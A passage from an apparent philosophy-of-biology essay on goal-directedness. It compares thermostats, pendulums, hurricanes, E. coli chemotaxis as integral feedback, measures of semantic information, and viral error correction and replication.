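If we push the ball to the 10-centimetre mark and open a window until the room is at 10 degrees, then release the ball and shut the window, both readings are 15.1 after one hour, 16.9 after two and 17.6 after three. Someone who saw only the numbers could not tell which set came from the heater.

Watching for longer doesn't help to tell the thermostat from the ball. If the temperature outside drops to −10 degrees, the heated room settles at 17, one degree lower than before, while an unheated room would cool by ten. But a steady push on the ball also shifts its resting place a little, and the shift is smaller in a steeper bowl. A stronger heater response has the same effect as a steeper bowl. With *bk* at 9.9, the same drop outside would lower the room only from 19.8 degrees to 19.7.

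An observer would also infer the wrong goal from the numbers. The dial is set to 20, but the room never reaches 20 in cold weather, because a proportional heater runs only when the temperature is below the setting. The observer would report a goal of 18. Okasha makes the general point that a process's behaviour leaves its goal heavily underdetermined, and here the behaviour would mislead even someone who already knew that the system had a goal.

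### Turning the dial, blinding the sensor, cutting the power

Interfering with the two systems quickly shows how they differ. Turning the thermostat's dial from 20 to 22 doesn't immediately change the air or the walls, so the room initially stays at 18. But the heater now responds to a gap of four degrees, and the room warms to 19.8.

Sliding the bowl two centimetres to the right is the closest equivalent to turning a thermostat's dial, and the ball then settles two centimetres further right. But the bowl, like a riverbed, does this by pushing, whereas the dial supplies no heat itself.

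Interfering with the sensor is more revealing. Suppose it sticks at 18. The heater goes on supplying 1.8 degrees an hour, and the fault has no effect until the weather changes. When the outside temperature drops to −10, the room sinks to 8 degrees, whereas a working sensor would have held it at 17. Or suppose it is 0 degrees outside and someone tapes a cold pack to the sensor so that it always reads 15. The heater then supplies 4.5 degrees an hour, and the room warms toward 45 degrees if the heater is powerful enough. Both failures are possible because the heater responds to a reading, which can be false. The ball responds directly to the slope under it, so it has no reading to falsify.

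When the power is cut, the room cools towards 0 degrees. With only the leak acting, it cools at a tenth of the earlier rate and is at about 6.6 degrees after ten hours. The ball has no power supply to cut and stays at the bottom. This test distinguishes the room from the ball, but not from a hurricane or a convection cell, which also fade when their energy stops. The sensor is needed to distinguish the room from those.

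### Why a pendulum has no goal

Bedau calls it the "equilibrium problem" to exclude pendulums and marbles in bowls without also excluding real goal-directed systems. Nagel thought that if we granted pendulums goals, the term "goal-directed" would cover almost every process and be superfluous. Bedau adds that a broken device would then count as aiming at whatever its fault produced. Whether a system has a goal also doesn't depend on whether somebody cares about its resting state. Caring where a marble stops doesn't give the marble a goal, and there are surely undiscovered organisms whose goals interest nobody.

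Nagel's solution was to require that some of the variables in the system be independent of one another. Bedau tries several readings of this, and each one fails:

- *At least two independent variables govern the system.* A pendulum hanging from a rubber band, whose length changes with the temperature, meets this condition.
- *There are two independent restoring forces.* A steel bob above a magnet has gravity and magnetism to bring it back.
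- *The restoring forces are coordinated.* This excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the water in the blood.
- *The system's own structure, and not just a law of nature, links the disturbance to the response.* Nagel's example is the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. Unhitch it, and any spread of the arms is compatible with any engine speed. But a marble's return also depends on structure, as anyone can show by smashing the bowl.

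A more roundabout causal chain doesn't give a system a goal either. Bedau's example is one pendulum hanging from another, with a rubber band whose temperature depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge.

These pendulums are counterexamples to Nagel's conditions, but not to the sensor test. The last contraption would need a traffic counter, which someone could blind, but the counter registers vehicles, not the bob's distance from rest. Bedau says in a note that similar conclusions apply to definitions based on internal mechanisms, such as feedback loops. His pendulums don't show this, because none of them contains a mechanism that measures an error.

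Bedau's own answer is that a pendulum isn't goal-directed because its return need not benefit anyone or anything. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people who use the engine. He imagines an animal whose organ of balance is a marble-like body in a bowl-like cavity. The marble rolls just as it would in an ordinary bowl, but it is part of a goal-directed system because its rolling helps the animal stay upright. Bedau proposes value as a necessary condition for goal-directedness, but not a sufficient one. He also uses it to distinguish a plant from the whirlpool in a bath. Both need water to persist, but water is good only for the plant, because only the plant has interests.

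This view fits ordinary judgments well, but it has serious drawbacks. Examining only the marble and the bowl wouldn't show whether the marble's return serves a goal. That would also take a theory of which things have interests, which Bedau says he doesn't provide. Without one, the contrast between the plant and the whirlpool rests mostly on widely shared opinion. A heater still running in an abandoned house is also a difficult case, since it benefits nobody. Bedau allows that it may be enough for someone to have intended the behaviour to be of value, but then whether the heater is goal-directed depends on the past intentions of someone who may be dead.

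Nagel was not sure that an objective line always separates goal-directed systems from others. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, quotes a passage from Nagel's 1961 book about falling bodies and rising smoke, which people stopped regarding as goal-directed as physics improved. The same could happen to some of today's examples, but probably not to the thermostat, because engineers already understand its physics completely and their explanation still includes a setting and a measured difference from it.

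### Goals far from equilibrium

Francis Heylighen, who works on cybernetics in Brussels, distinguishes goal-directed systems from stable ones by their use of energy. *Goal-directedness*, which he wrote with C. Joslyn on Principia Cybernetica Web, notes that a goal resembles a stable equilibrium because different starting points lead to the same end. But a stable system reaches equilibrium without doing any work, while a goal-directed system has to intervene to reach and hold a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium.

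In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen defines a goal as an attractor that lies far from equilibrium. The system compensates for any disturbance that leaves it within the attractor's basin, the set of states that lead to it. He argues that this explains persistence, plasticity and negative feedback together. The definition excludes the ball, because its resting place is an ordinary equilibrium. A room held at 18 degrees is not at equilibrium, since its temperature drifts once the power is cut. The definition doesn't require anyone to benefit or to intend anything.

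However, this criterion also admits storms. A hurricane over a warm sea approaches the same steady wind speed whether its winds start out faster or slower, and that speed is far from equilibrium. Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, add a condition that might help. The system must choose its direction, or appear to. A leaf goes wherever the wind blows, while a sailing boat can zigzag against the wind. But if appearing to choose is enough, whether a system qualifies again depends on the observer, and people do talk about hurricanes as if they were choosing where to go.

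The definition also makes failure hard to describe. With the dial unchanged, the room's attractor is 18 degrees on one day and 17 on a colder one. With the cold pack on the sensor, it is 45. If the goal is the attractor, the overheated room is reaching its goal, which is Bedau's complaint about broken devices. Busseniers and colleagues do describe negative feedback as correcting towards a reference value, which the dial could supply. The room would then have a goal of 20 degrees and be missing it. But this identifies the goal by the reference value instead of by being far from equilibrium.

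### Does a thermostat die?

Kunnas's test excludes both the ball and the storm because neither has a stored target or a measured error. *Telic Systems* states that a thermostat together with its room meets all five conditions. It clearly meets four, since it has walls, a dial, a sensor and a heater. The fifth, viability, is doubtful, because if the power in the example fails for a week and then returns, the temperature is within a degree of 18 again in about three hours.

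In a harsher winter, the claim could hold for the thermostat, but that would depend on the plumbing. If the heating runs on hot water, a hard frost can burst the pipes, so failing to keep the room warm can destroy the means of warming it. An electric heater in the same room, with the same dial and sensor, would survive.

One could also say that the *regulated* room perishes when the thermostat fails. But by that reasoning a clock perishes whenever it stops, and the condition excludes very little. Or one could point to the owner, who will eventually replace a thermostat that doesn't work. Kunnas accepts something similar for a central bank, which loses legitimacy if it keeps missing its target. But owners also replace broken toasters, so a toaster would meet the condition too.

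Kunnas defends the fifth condition by arguing that a system without it would be immortal in a way that no telic system is. A thermostat isn't immortal, since it corrodes and wears out, but it does so whether or not it keeps the room warm. He therefore has to either drop the condition or stop counting the thermostat as telic. Dropping the condition seems better, because the other four already distinguish the heated room from the ball.

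Nahas points out that an animal's self-regulation serves to keep the animal alive, while self-regulation in the machines that early cyberneticians built to model purpose had no such role. Ross Ashby, who built a self-stabilising machine called the homeostat, took the problem more seriously than most. In 1952 he described the organism as a mechanism whose basic task is to keep itself alive. But he compared its vital processes to a ship's dials, whose readings must stay within certain ranges, and Nahas objects that keeping them there has nothing to do with the ship's continued existence.

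### Whose goal is 20 degrees?

A thermostat contains its setting, but somebody put it there. Busseniers and colleagues write that the designers of such devices impose their goals, which is a little too simple for a device with a dial. The manufacturer chooses a range, perhaps 5 to 30 degrees, and the occupant chooses a number within it. If two people share a flat and one keeps turning the dial to 17 and the other to 22, the heater works towards whichever number was set last and has no number of its own to return to.

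Philosophers call a purpose *extrinsic* if it comes from a maker or user and *intrinsic* if it belongs to the thing itself, as an organism's purposes seem to. Rosenblueth and colleagues called the torpedo intrinsically purposeful, but they meant only that seeking the target is part of how a torpedo works, which isn't true of a gun. Nahas argues that cybernetics lost the older distinction in this way. He sides with critics such as the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that a goal must belong to an agent. An extrinsic purpose comes from someone who already has purposes, so not all purposes can be extrinsic.

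That seems right about ownership, and Principia Cybernetica Web partly agrees, since it attributes goals of their own only to systems that maintain themselves. But the setting does not exist only in the owner's mind. The heater will work towards 20 degrees while she sleeps, and even if she changes her mind but forgets to turn the dial. To predict the room's temperature tomorrow, one needs to know the dial setting. Her wishes explain why it is 20 and not 12, but knowing them won't improve the forecast, and neither will attributing beliefs about the room to the thermostat, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett does.

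## A bacterium swimming towards food

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long, swims towards sugars and amino acids and away from some harmful chemicals without anyone setting a target for it. Biologists call this movement chemotaxis. They understand its molecular parts unusually well, so they can ask whether particular proteins hold a target or measure an error.

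### Runs and tumbles

*E. coli* swims by rotating long filaments called flagella. When the motors at their base turn counter-clockwise, the cell moves forward in a fairly straight "run" of about a second. When the motors reverse, the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second and ends up pointing in a new, largely random direction. The cell can only change how long it runs before the next tumble, because it can't steer towards anything.

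A small difference in run length is enough to move a cell towards food. Suppose a cell swims along a line at 20 micrometres per second, and its runs last on average 1.1 seconds towards food and 0.9 seconds away from it. One run each way, with two tumbles, takes 2.2 seconds and brings the cell 4 micrometres closer, a net speed of about 1.8 micrometres per second. In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) tracked real cells and measured a similar speed. Where the concentration of an attractant rose by about 4% every tenth of a millimetre, the cells drifted up the gradient at 1.7 micrometres per second, or 6 millimetres an hour.

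*Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* describes how the signal reaches the motors. When receptors in the cell's membrane bind the attractant, an enzyme attached to them, CheA, becomes less active. CheA puts phosphate groups on a small protein called CheY, and CheY with phosphate makes the motors reverse. More attractant therefore means less CheY with phosphate, fewer reversals and longer runs.

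A swimming cell compares concentrations over time, not between its front and its back. In the gradient just described, the concentration differs by only 0.08% over the length of the cell, but by 0.8% over a one-second run. *Bacterial Chemotaxis in an Optical Trap* demonstrates comparison over time directly in another species, *Vibrio alginolyticus*. The experimenters used a focused laser beam to drag a cell towards or away from a pipette that leaked the amino acid serine. The cell's motor stopped reversing as the cell moved towards the serine and reversed often as it moved away. Bacteria that crawl slowly over surfaces, however, can compare concentrations across their own length, as *Individual bacterial cells can use spatial sensing of chemical gradients* (2024) reports.

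### A chemical memory

To detect a change in concentration, the cell needs some trace of what the concentration was a few seconds ago. It keeps this trace on its receptors, in the form of small chemical tags called methyl groups. The enzyme CheR adds these tags, and the enzyme CheB removes them. Extra methyl groups raise CheA's activity, which offsets the effect of the attractant. CheA's activity therefore depends on both the binding sites, which reflect the concentration now, and the tags, which change slowly and so reflect the concentration several seconds earlier.

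Mattingly and colleagues watched this happen in cells held in place. They attached fluorescent tags to CheY and to the protein that removes its phosphate, so that the cell's light indicated how active CheA was. Once the cells had settled in a steady concentration of attractant, the experimenters raised or lowered it by 10%. CheA's activity changed within a fraction of a second, then gradually returned towards its earlier level even though the concentration stayed at its new value. According to their fitted curve, about 36% of the response remained after 10 seconds and 5% after 30.

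This return to the earlier level in constant surroundings is called adaptation. Without it, a cell that reached moderately rich water would keep suppressing its tumbles and could not respond properly to still richer water nearby. *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli* (Hansen, Endres and Wingreen, 2008) presents a molecular model that adapts precisely over several orders of magnitude of concentration. In real cells, however, adaptation becomes less precise as the concentration of attractant rises, according to experiments reported in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* (Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues, 2014).

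### Why this is integral feedback

Near-exact adaptation needs explaining, because most ways of compensating for a disturbance leave some of it uncorrected. *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* gives the reason in a simplified model. CheR works on inactive receptors and CheB on active ones. Methyl groups therefore accumulate when activity is low and disappear when it is high, and the two rates balance at only one level of activity. The concentration of attractant appears in neither rate, so it can't shift the balance point. In its simplest form:

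d*m*/d*t* = *k*(*a*₀ − *a*)

Here *m* is the amount of methylation, *a* is the activity, *a*₀ is the level at which the two rates balance and *k* is a constant. Methylation stops changing only when *a* equals *a*₀. Adding up the changes since the start gives:

*m*(*t*) = *m*(0) + *k* ∫ (*a*₀ − *a*) d*t*

The methyl groups thus record a running total of all past errors, a mechanism engineers call integral feedback. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* credits Yi and colleagues with showing that this feedback accounts for perfect adaptation in chemotaxis.

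The proportional heater in the earlier example left its room at 18 degrees with the dial at 20. A heater with integral feedback would keep raising its output as long as the room was below 20. With 0 degrees outside, the room would settle at 20 with the heater supplying 2 degrees an hour. If the temperature outside fell to −10, the heater's output would rise to 3 degrees an hour, and the room would return to 20.

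The bacterium's stored level, *a*₀, passes the intervention test because altering how fast the two enzymes work changes the activity to which the cell returns. But *a*₀ sets how often a resting cell tumbles and contains no information about food, so a cell can stay at *a*₀ indefinitely in uniform water with no food. The cell climbs a food gradient only because methylation corrects its activity slowly. If the correction were instant, activity would never leave *a*₀, and the cell would wander at random through even the steepest gradient.

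The cell climbs the gradient because of how its parts connect. Attractant lowers CheA's activity, and lower activity means longer runs. If either link were reversed, a cell with the same receptors in the same water would swim away from food. These links, which the cell inherits through its genome, are the best candidate for a specification of the end. They specify "more of this chemical" rather than a particular place or amount. The cell also corrects departures from that end, since a run in the wrong direction raises CheA's activity and so tends to finish sooner.

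### How little information the cell gets

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. To tell before each tumble whether the concentration was rising or falling, a cell would need about one bit per run, or one bit a second.

*E. coli* gets far less. Mattingly and colleagues combined their measurements of CheA's responses and random fluctuations with the movements of swimming cells, and estimated the rate at which information about the gradient reaches CheA:

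rate = 0.22 × *g*² bits per second

The steepness *g* is the relative change in concentration per millimetre. In the gradient of 4% per tenth of a millimetre, *g* is 0.4 and the rate is 0.035 bits a second. In a gradient a quarter as steep, the rate is about 0.002 bits a second. Each decision to tumble is therefore only slightly better than chance, and the cell makes progress because it makes thousands of these decisions an hour.

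Mattingly and colleagues also calculated the maximum speed at which a cell can climb a gradient for a given information rate. A hundredth of a bit per second is enough to climb at about 6% of swimming speed. Real cells climbed at about 66% of the maximum speed for the information they had, so they wasted little of it. According to *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024), the random arrival of molecules at the cell would allow an information rate orders of magnitude higher, so the actual limit lies inside the cell.

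### Information that a system needs

Counting bits does not show whether the bits matter to the cell. A rock warms in the sun, so its temperature carries information about the weather, but the rock has no use for it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a way to separate the bits that matter. They call the information that a system needs in order to go on existing *semantic information*, and they define it by an intervention:

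1. Choose a system, its surroundings and a length of time. Measure the mutual information between system and surroundings, which is how much the state of one reduces uncertainty about the other.
2. Choose a measure of viability, the system's capacity to go on existing.
3. Scramble some of the correlations between system and surroundings, let both run on, and see how far viability falls.
4. Find the scrambling that destroys the most information without changing viability. Whatever information is left is the semantic information.

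In a thought experiment, bacteria live in narrow channels. Each channel has food at its left or right end, and the light outside is red or blue. All four combinations are equally common. Every cell contains one molecule whose shape matches the side with the food and another whose shape matches the colour of the light, so it holds two bits about its surroundings. The cell swims to the side that the first molecule indicates, and the second molecule has no effect. Cells that reach food survive the day with probability 0.9, and the others with probability 0.1. To scramble a bit, an experimenter replaces the molecule that carries it with the matching molecule from a cell picked at random.

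| Scrambled | Bits left | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0.9 |
| Light | 1 | 0.9 |
| Food | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 | 0.5 |

The 0.5 is the average of 0.9 and 0.1, since a cell with a random food molecule goes the right way half the time. The cell has one bit of semantic information, which raises its chance of survival by 0.4. Kolchinsky and Wolpert would put its *semantic efficiency*, the share of its information that contributes to its survival, at one half.

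Even information about food can be partly useless in their own model. An agent starts in the middle of five places and has exact information about which one contains food, which is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. It can eat food one place away without moving, so it doesn't matter which of the three middle places has the food. Only the distinction between far left, far right and near affects survival, and that comes to 1.37 bits.

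The table measures viability by the chance of survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention this option but prefer low entropy, because only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium. Low entropy is necessary for life but, as they acknowledge, a crude sign of it. A human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a human who turned into a rhinoceros might count as having survived. McShaffrey and Beer (2026), in *Viability Space Decomposition*, instead treat an organism as alive until one of a set of variables crosses its limit. They point out that an organism dies long before it reaches equilibrium with its surroundings.

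### What the measure makes of hurricanes and thermostats

Kolchinsky and Wolpert apply their definition to a hurricane. If someone could swap hurricanes between patches of warm sea under cool air, the storms would be about as strong an hour later as if they had stayed put, so a hurricane's information about its surroundings does very little to keep it going. But if a bird that had hidden food in one forest were moved to another, its memories of the hiding places would no longer match anything, and it would be more likely to starve within the year. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, likewise write that hurricanes may be able to persist far from equilibrium without semantic information, whereas organisms use it to stay alive.

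The result for hurricanes depends on where the swap can place them, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that the scientist has to choose this range of surroundings. If the swap could also move storms from sea to land, many would die out within hours, and the correlation between storms and warm water would count as information they need.

Thermostats fare worse by this measure than in Kunnas's account. A thermostat usually survives when its sensor is scrambled, so it has almost no semantic information. The measure therefore combines two questions worth keeping separate: whether a system registers its surroundings and whether its existence depends on doing so.

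How much a bacterium's survival depends on chemotaxis varies with its surroundings. In a well-stirred flask of broth, food is equally plentiful everywhere, so scrambling the receptors' signal would hardly affect survival. Where food is patchy, chemotaxis gives cells an advantage over cells that merely swim about, according to *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*. The same cell can therefore depend on chemotaxis in a pond but not in a flask, though it needs to control its salt and water equally in both.

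### A forager with a faulty sensor

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, measured semantic information in a simulated forager. The forager moves through a square field at constant speed, burning fuel. Food appears and decays at random places. When a piece comes within sensing range, the forager turns towards it and keeps going straight until it collects some food. If it runs out of fuel, it dies.

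Sowinski and colleagues scrambled the forager's information by making its aim inaccurate. They tried 200 levels of inaccuracy and ran 10,000 foragers at each. Small errors barely changed the average lifetime, but it fell steeply once the inaccuracy passed a certain point.

Geometry explains where that point lies. The forager collects any food that comes within a radius *r* of it, and it senses food at up to a distance *R*. If its aim is off by an angle θ, it passes food at the edge of its range at a distance of *R* sin θ. It always collects the food if that distance is less than *r*, so the largest harmless error satisfies:

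sin θ = *r*/*R*

In the main simulations *R* was four times *r*, which gives an angle of 14.5 degrees. Aiming to within 14.5 degrees either way narrows a full circle to 29 degrees, which takes log₂(360/29), or about 3.6 bits. Sowinski and colleagues call this the *semantic threshold*. Further accuracy only shortens the forager's path a little. Foragers with an accurate enough aim lived about 15 times as long as a full tank lasts. For a completely random aim, Sowinski and colleagues' formula gives an average lifetime of 0.83 of a tank.

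Changing the forager's speed or its way of searching did not move the threshold. This is not very surprising, since all the foragers moved in a straight line once they had a target. The figure of 3.6 bits should not be applied to *E. coli*, which gets by on hundredths of a bit per second. The bacterium gets another chance about every second, while the forager aims once and cannot correct itself on the way.

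A threshold by itself does not identify an agent either. Bartlett and colleagues cite similar thresholds in a model planet whose daisies regulate its temperature and in networks of coupled oscillators.

### The energy price of a bit

Information also has a minimum price in energy. By a principle named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit at absolute temperature *T* releases at least this much heat:

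*k*ᴮ *T* ln 2

Boltzmann's constant, *k*<sub>B</sub>, is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, so at 300 kelvin the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the same quantity as the least work needed to acquire one bit of information, and stress that a real system may need much more.

*E. coli* uses much more energy than Landauer's limit requires. Cells power most of their work with a molecule called ATP, which releases roughly 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules when a cell breaks it down. At Landauer's limit, one ATP molecule would provide enough energy for about 28 bits, which would last a bacterium about three quarters of an hour at a hundredth of a bit per second.

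CheA uses one ATP each time it puts a phosphate on CheY. A cell has thousands of CheY molecules, and their phosphates have to turn over quickly or the motors would respond to outdated signals. A deliberately low guess of 1,000 ATP per second is 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per second. Landauer's minimum for a hundredth of a bit per second is 3 × 10⁻²³ joules per second, so at that rate the cell uses more than two million times the minimum.

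A well-fed *E. coli* can easily supply a thousand ATP. It gets that many from about 50 molecules of glucose, and it takes in several hundred thousand glucose molecules every second. The physical minimum energy for erasing information therefore hardly constrains the bacterium. Nor does this minimum distinguish telic systems from non-telic ones, because it applies equally to a computer erasing random numbers.

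### The same information with opposite results

A system can have plenty of information and use it badly. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) show this in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* with two simple controllers. Each receives a random yes-or-no challenge and has to give the matching response. In both, the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the internal channel 5% and the actuator 10%. The only difference is that one controller acts on the signal as it arrives, while the other inverts it first.

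The first controller succeeds whenever the number of errors is even, because two errors cancel out:

success = (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8)/2 = 0.788

The inverting controller succeeds in the remaining cases, with probability 0.212. Simulations of 100,000 challenges for each controller matched these figures. Yet each link carries exactly the same amount of information in both controllers, with 0.53 bits through the sensor, 0.71 through the internal channel and 0.53 through the actuator. Inverting a signal loses no information, since anyone who knows about the inversion can undo it.

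LuValle and colleagues also prove that regulation requires some information when the challenge is unpredictable, no single response works for every challenge and the challenge can't reach the response by another route. Under these conditions, a controller needs at least a quarter of a bit through each link to succeed 78.8% of the time. But measuring the amount of information can't show whether the regulation works.

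Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition only partly solves this problem. They consider a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it. In the channels of the earlier example, the mutant would survive with probability 0.1, and scrambling its food molecule would raise that to 0.5. It has one bit of semantic information, like the normal cell, but its *value of information* is −0.4 instead of +0.4. The sign comes from the effect on survival, which LuValle and colleagues' information profile leaves out.

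Survival is also why the inversion counts as a fault. *E. coli* swims away from repellents, but swimming away from a sugar in the same way would be harmful. Judged only by its movements, the mutant is as goal-directed as the normal cell, but pursuing its goal will kill it.

### Is the direction in the cell or in the water?

Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, argues that what directs the bacterium is outside the cell. He set out an early version of his view, now called field theory, in *Upper-directed systems* (2012). On this view, a goal-directed thing moves inside a larger structure, a field, that directs it. For a homing torpedo, the field is the sound around the target ship, and for a bacterium it is the chemical gradient.

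Field theory offers a simple explanation of why goal-directed things recover from disturbances. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, describe a bacterium that keeps moving towards a piece of sugar in the middle of a dish despite small random disturbances. Wherever the disturbances leave it, it is still in a gradient that rises towards the sugar. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, add that such a field allows for error. They compare it to a helium balloon drifting across a room, which carries its atoms along while each moves freely inside.

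McShea is right that the cell contains no map. Its memory covers a few seconds, and nothing in it represents the middle of the dish. If someone moves the sugar, a cell with the same genome and proteins ends up somewhere else. Without a gradient, those proteins produce only a random walk.

Field theorists accept that the cell's machinery matters. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), which defends the theory, discusses a beetle that uses polarised light to move away from a dung pile, and calls the mechanisms inside the beetle "undeniably necessary". But the bacterium's machinery both makes movement possible and determines which way along the gradient the cell goes. *E. coli* swims inwards in a dish with a sugar concentrated in the middle, and outwards in a dish with a repellent concentrated there. The two gradients have the same shape, so the difference has to come from how the cell responds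 to each chemical.

Experiments by Mattingly and colleagues on fixed cells support the same conclusion. They raised the concentration throughout the cells' surroundings, so no direction led to a richer place. CheA still responded as it would in a cell swimming towards food. The change over time produced a false reading of a gradient in space, much as a cold pack on a thermostat's sensor produces a false reading of a cold room.

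Field theory fits the ball in the bowl better than it fits the bacterium. The bowl pushes the ball, but a chemical gradient barely pushes a bacterium. The cell powers its own swimming, and a dead cell in the same gradient just drifts.

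## Viruses and the genetic code as a specification of ends

*Telic Systems* counts viruses as telic and hurricanes as non-telic, even though a virus particle outside a cell drifts much as a dead bacterium does. The particle has no motor or metabolism, and some kinds form crystals. Viruses are an unusual test of the distinction because most of the machinery that carries out a virus's instructions belongs to its host cell.

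### From particle to infected cell

The virus T4, which infects *E. coli*, goes through five steps:

1. **Attachment.** The particle bumps into a bacterium by chance, and fibres on its tail stick to particular molecules on the cell's surface.
2. **Injection.** The tail contracts and drives a tube into the cell. The virus's DNA, about 169,000 pairs of chemical letters long, passes through.
3. **Takeover.** The bacterium's enzymes begin to read the viral genes. Some of the resulting proteins shut down the bacterium's own genes and break up its chromosome.
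4. **Construction.** Viral enzymes copy the viral DNA, while other viral proteins form heads and tails separately at the cell's inner membrane. The empty heads move inwards, fill with DNA and then join the tails.
5. **Release.** About half an hour after injection, viral proteins break open the cell, and a hundred or more new particles escape.

The particle takes part only in the first two steps. Like a mousetrap, it uses stored energy, which was put into its tail during assembly. Its empty shell stays outside the cell.

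In *Manipulation of cellular syntheses and the nature of viruses* (2011), the microbiologist Patrick Forterre argues that viruses are commonly seen as not alive because people confuse the virus with its particle. He calls the particle a virion and the infected cell a "virocell", and regards the virocell as the living form of the virus. A T4-infected cell no longer has a bacterial genome, so he no longer considers it a bacterium. He quotes the virologist Jean-Michel Claverie, who compares mistaking the virion for the virus to looking at a sperm cell and calling it a human. Forterre counts the roughly 20% of marine bacteria that carry an infection as viruses.

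Virus particles are generally inert outside cells, but at least one virus, from hot acidic springs, grows two tails after leaving its host. Still, most viral activity happens inside the infected cell. *Viral infection in the ocean* reports that many viruses carry genes that change the cell's metabolism, including genes for photosynthesis.

Kunnas chooses almost the same unit for a different reason. A virion has a genome but can't act on it, just as a thermostat can't heat anything by itself. He therefore applies his test to the virus together with its host during replication.

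An article from EMBS, a society of biomedical engineers, questions whether a virus and a living cell can form a single entity. The doubt is strongest when the host's genome survives, as it does in many infections. Forterre accepts that two organisms then share one cell. Brown (2016), in *Are viruses alive?*, argues that viruses are not alive but considers the question largely moot.

Whether a virus pursues an end depends partly on how much of the host one includes in the system, but not on whether the virus is alive. An infected bacterium still regulates its salt and water for a while, and if that counts as the virus's error correction, every virus automatically qualifies as pursuing an end. A more demanding test is whether anything in the infected cell detects departures from what the *viral* genome specifies.

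### Does an infection correct its errors?

Kunnas claims that a virus replicates to specification "through detected error in viral-product output", but he gives no example. This is true of some viruses at one stage of their replication, but not of viruses in general.

A virus's protein shell usually assembles without an error signal. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Origins of biological teleology*, describe this assembly as a variant of crystallisation, in which the pieces fit together spontaneously. They call such a process "terminal" because it runs until no further spontaneous change is possible. They reserve "target" for states that a system must do work to reach.

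T4 does have a mechanism that responds to one feature of the product, how full the head is. A molecular motor pushes DNA into each head, and an enzyme cuts the DNA once the head is full. A normal head holds slightly more than one genome, but occasionally a head forms too short and receives only about two thirds of one. The resulting particle can't complete an infection alone, but no part of the cell checks whether the genome inside is complete, and the cell releases the particle with the rest.

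Error correction is easier to find in the copying of the genome. T4's DNA-copying enzyme can remove a wrongly matched letter and replace it. Most viruses with RNA genomes, including polio and influenza, have no such proofreading. In each cell they infect, they typically miscopy between one letter in a million and one in ten thousand.

Unlike most RNA viruses, coronaviruses have an enzyme, called ExoN, that clips mismatched letters off the end of the growing RNA copy. Their genomes are also unusually long for RNA viruses, at about 30,000 letters. In *Infidelity of SARS-CoV Nsp14-Exonuclease Mutant Virus Replication Is Revealed by Complete Genome Sequencing*, Eckerle and colleagues (2010) disabled ExoN in the virus that causes SARS. The mutant still grew, though less well, and its mutation frequency rose 21-fold.

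If the normal virus makes one error per million letters copied, a genome of 30,000 letters acquires 0.03 errors per copy on average, and *e*⁻⁰·⁰³, or about 97%, of the copies are perfect. With 21 times as many errors, the mutant averages 0.63 per copy, and only 53% of its copies are perfect. After ten rounds of copying without selection, 74% of the normal virus's genomes would still match the original, compared with about one in 500 of the mutant's.

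This is real error correction, because experimenters can disable the proofreading while the copying continues. But ExoN works only on mismatches between the new strand and the template it is copied from. If the template already contains a mutation, the enzyme helps to preserve it. The standard for correction is therefore the template's current sequence, and no master copy exists from which to restore an earlier version.

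### Correction and selection

Viruses without proofreading can look stable because selection removes bad copies. Suppose an infected cell releases 100 particles and 30 of them have a mutation that makes them useless. The other 70 infect new cells, so most of the next generation resembles the original virus even though nothing repaired the 30 faulty genomes.

Selection also has no fixed standard to return to, unlike a thermostat, which keeps its setting even when that temperature is hard to reach. If a patient takes an antiviral drug, for example, a rare resistant mutant can replace the original type within days.

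Selection can even favour incomplete genomes. In cell cultures heavily infected with influenza virus, genomes with large deletions often accumulate because shorter RNA takes less time to copy. These genomes can't reproduce alone, but they use proteins made from complete genomes in the same cell. If the infected cell compared its products with a full viral genome, it would detect these deletions more easily than any other error.

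García-Valdecasas and Deacon report that natural selection is often compared to a passive sieve, which sorts organisms without explaining the work each one does to survive. Kunnas also denies that an evolving lineage is telic, although the individual organisms in it are. He therefore can't count selection among virions as the correction that an RNA virus lacks.

### Killing the cell or lying dormant

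The best evidence that viruses use information comes from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. After phage lambda enters an *E. coli* cell, it can either multiply and burst the cell or insert its DNA into the bacterium's chromosome and lie dormant. The bacterium then copies the viral DNA each time it divides.

The outcome depends partly on a viral protein called CII. If enough of it accumulates, it switches on the genes needed for dormancy. A bacterial enzyme breaks CII down more slowly when the bacterium is starving. Several phages infecting one cell also produce more CII than a single phage. Dormancy is therefore more likely when the cell is a poor place to multiply, or when phages are numerous and uninfected bacteria may be running out.

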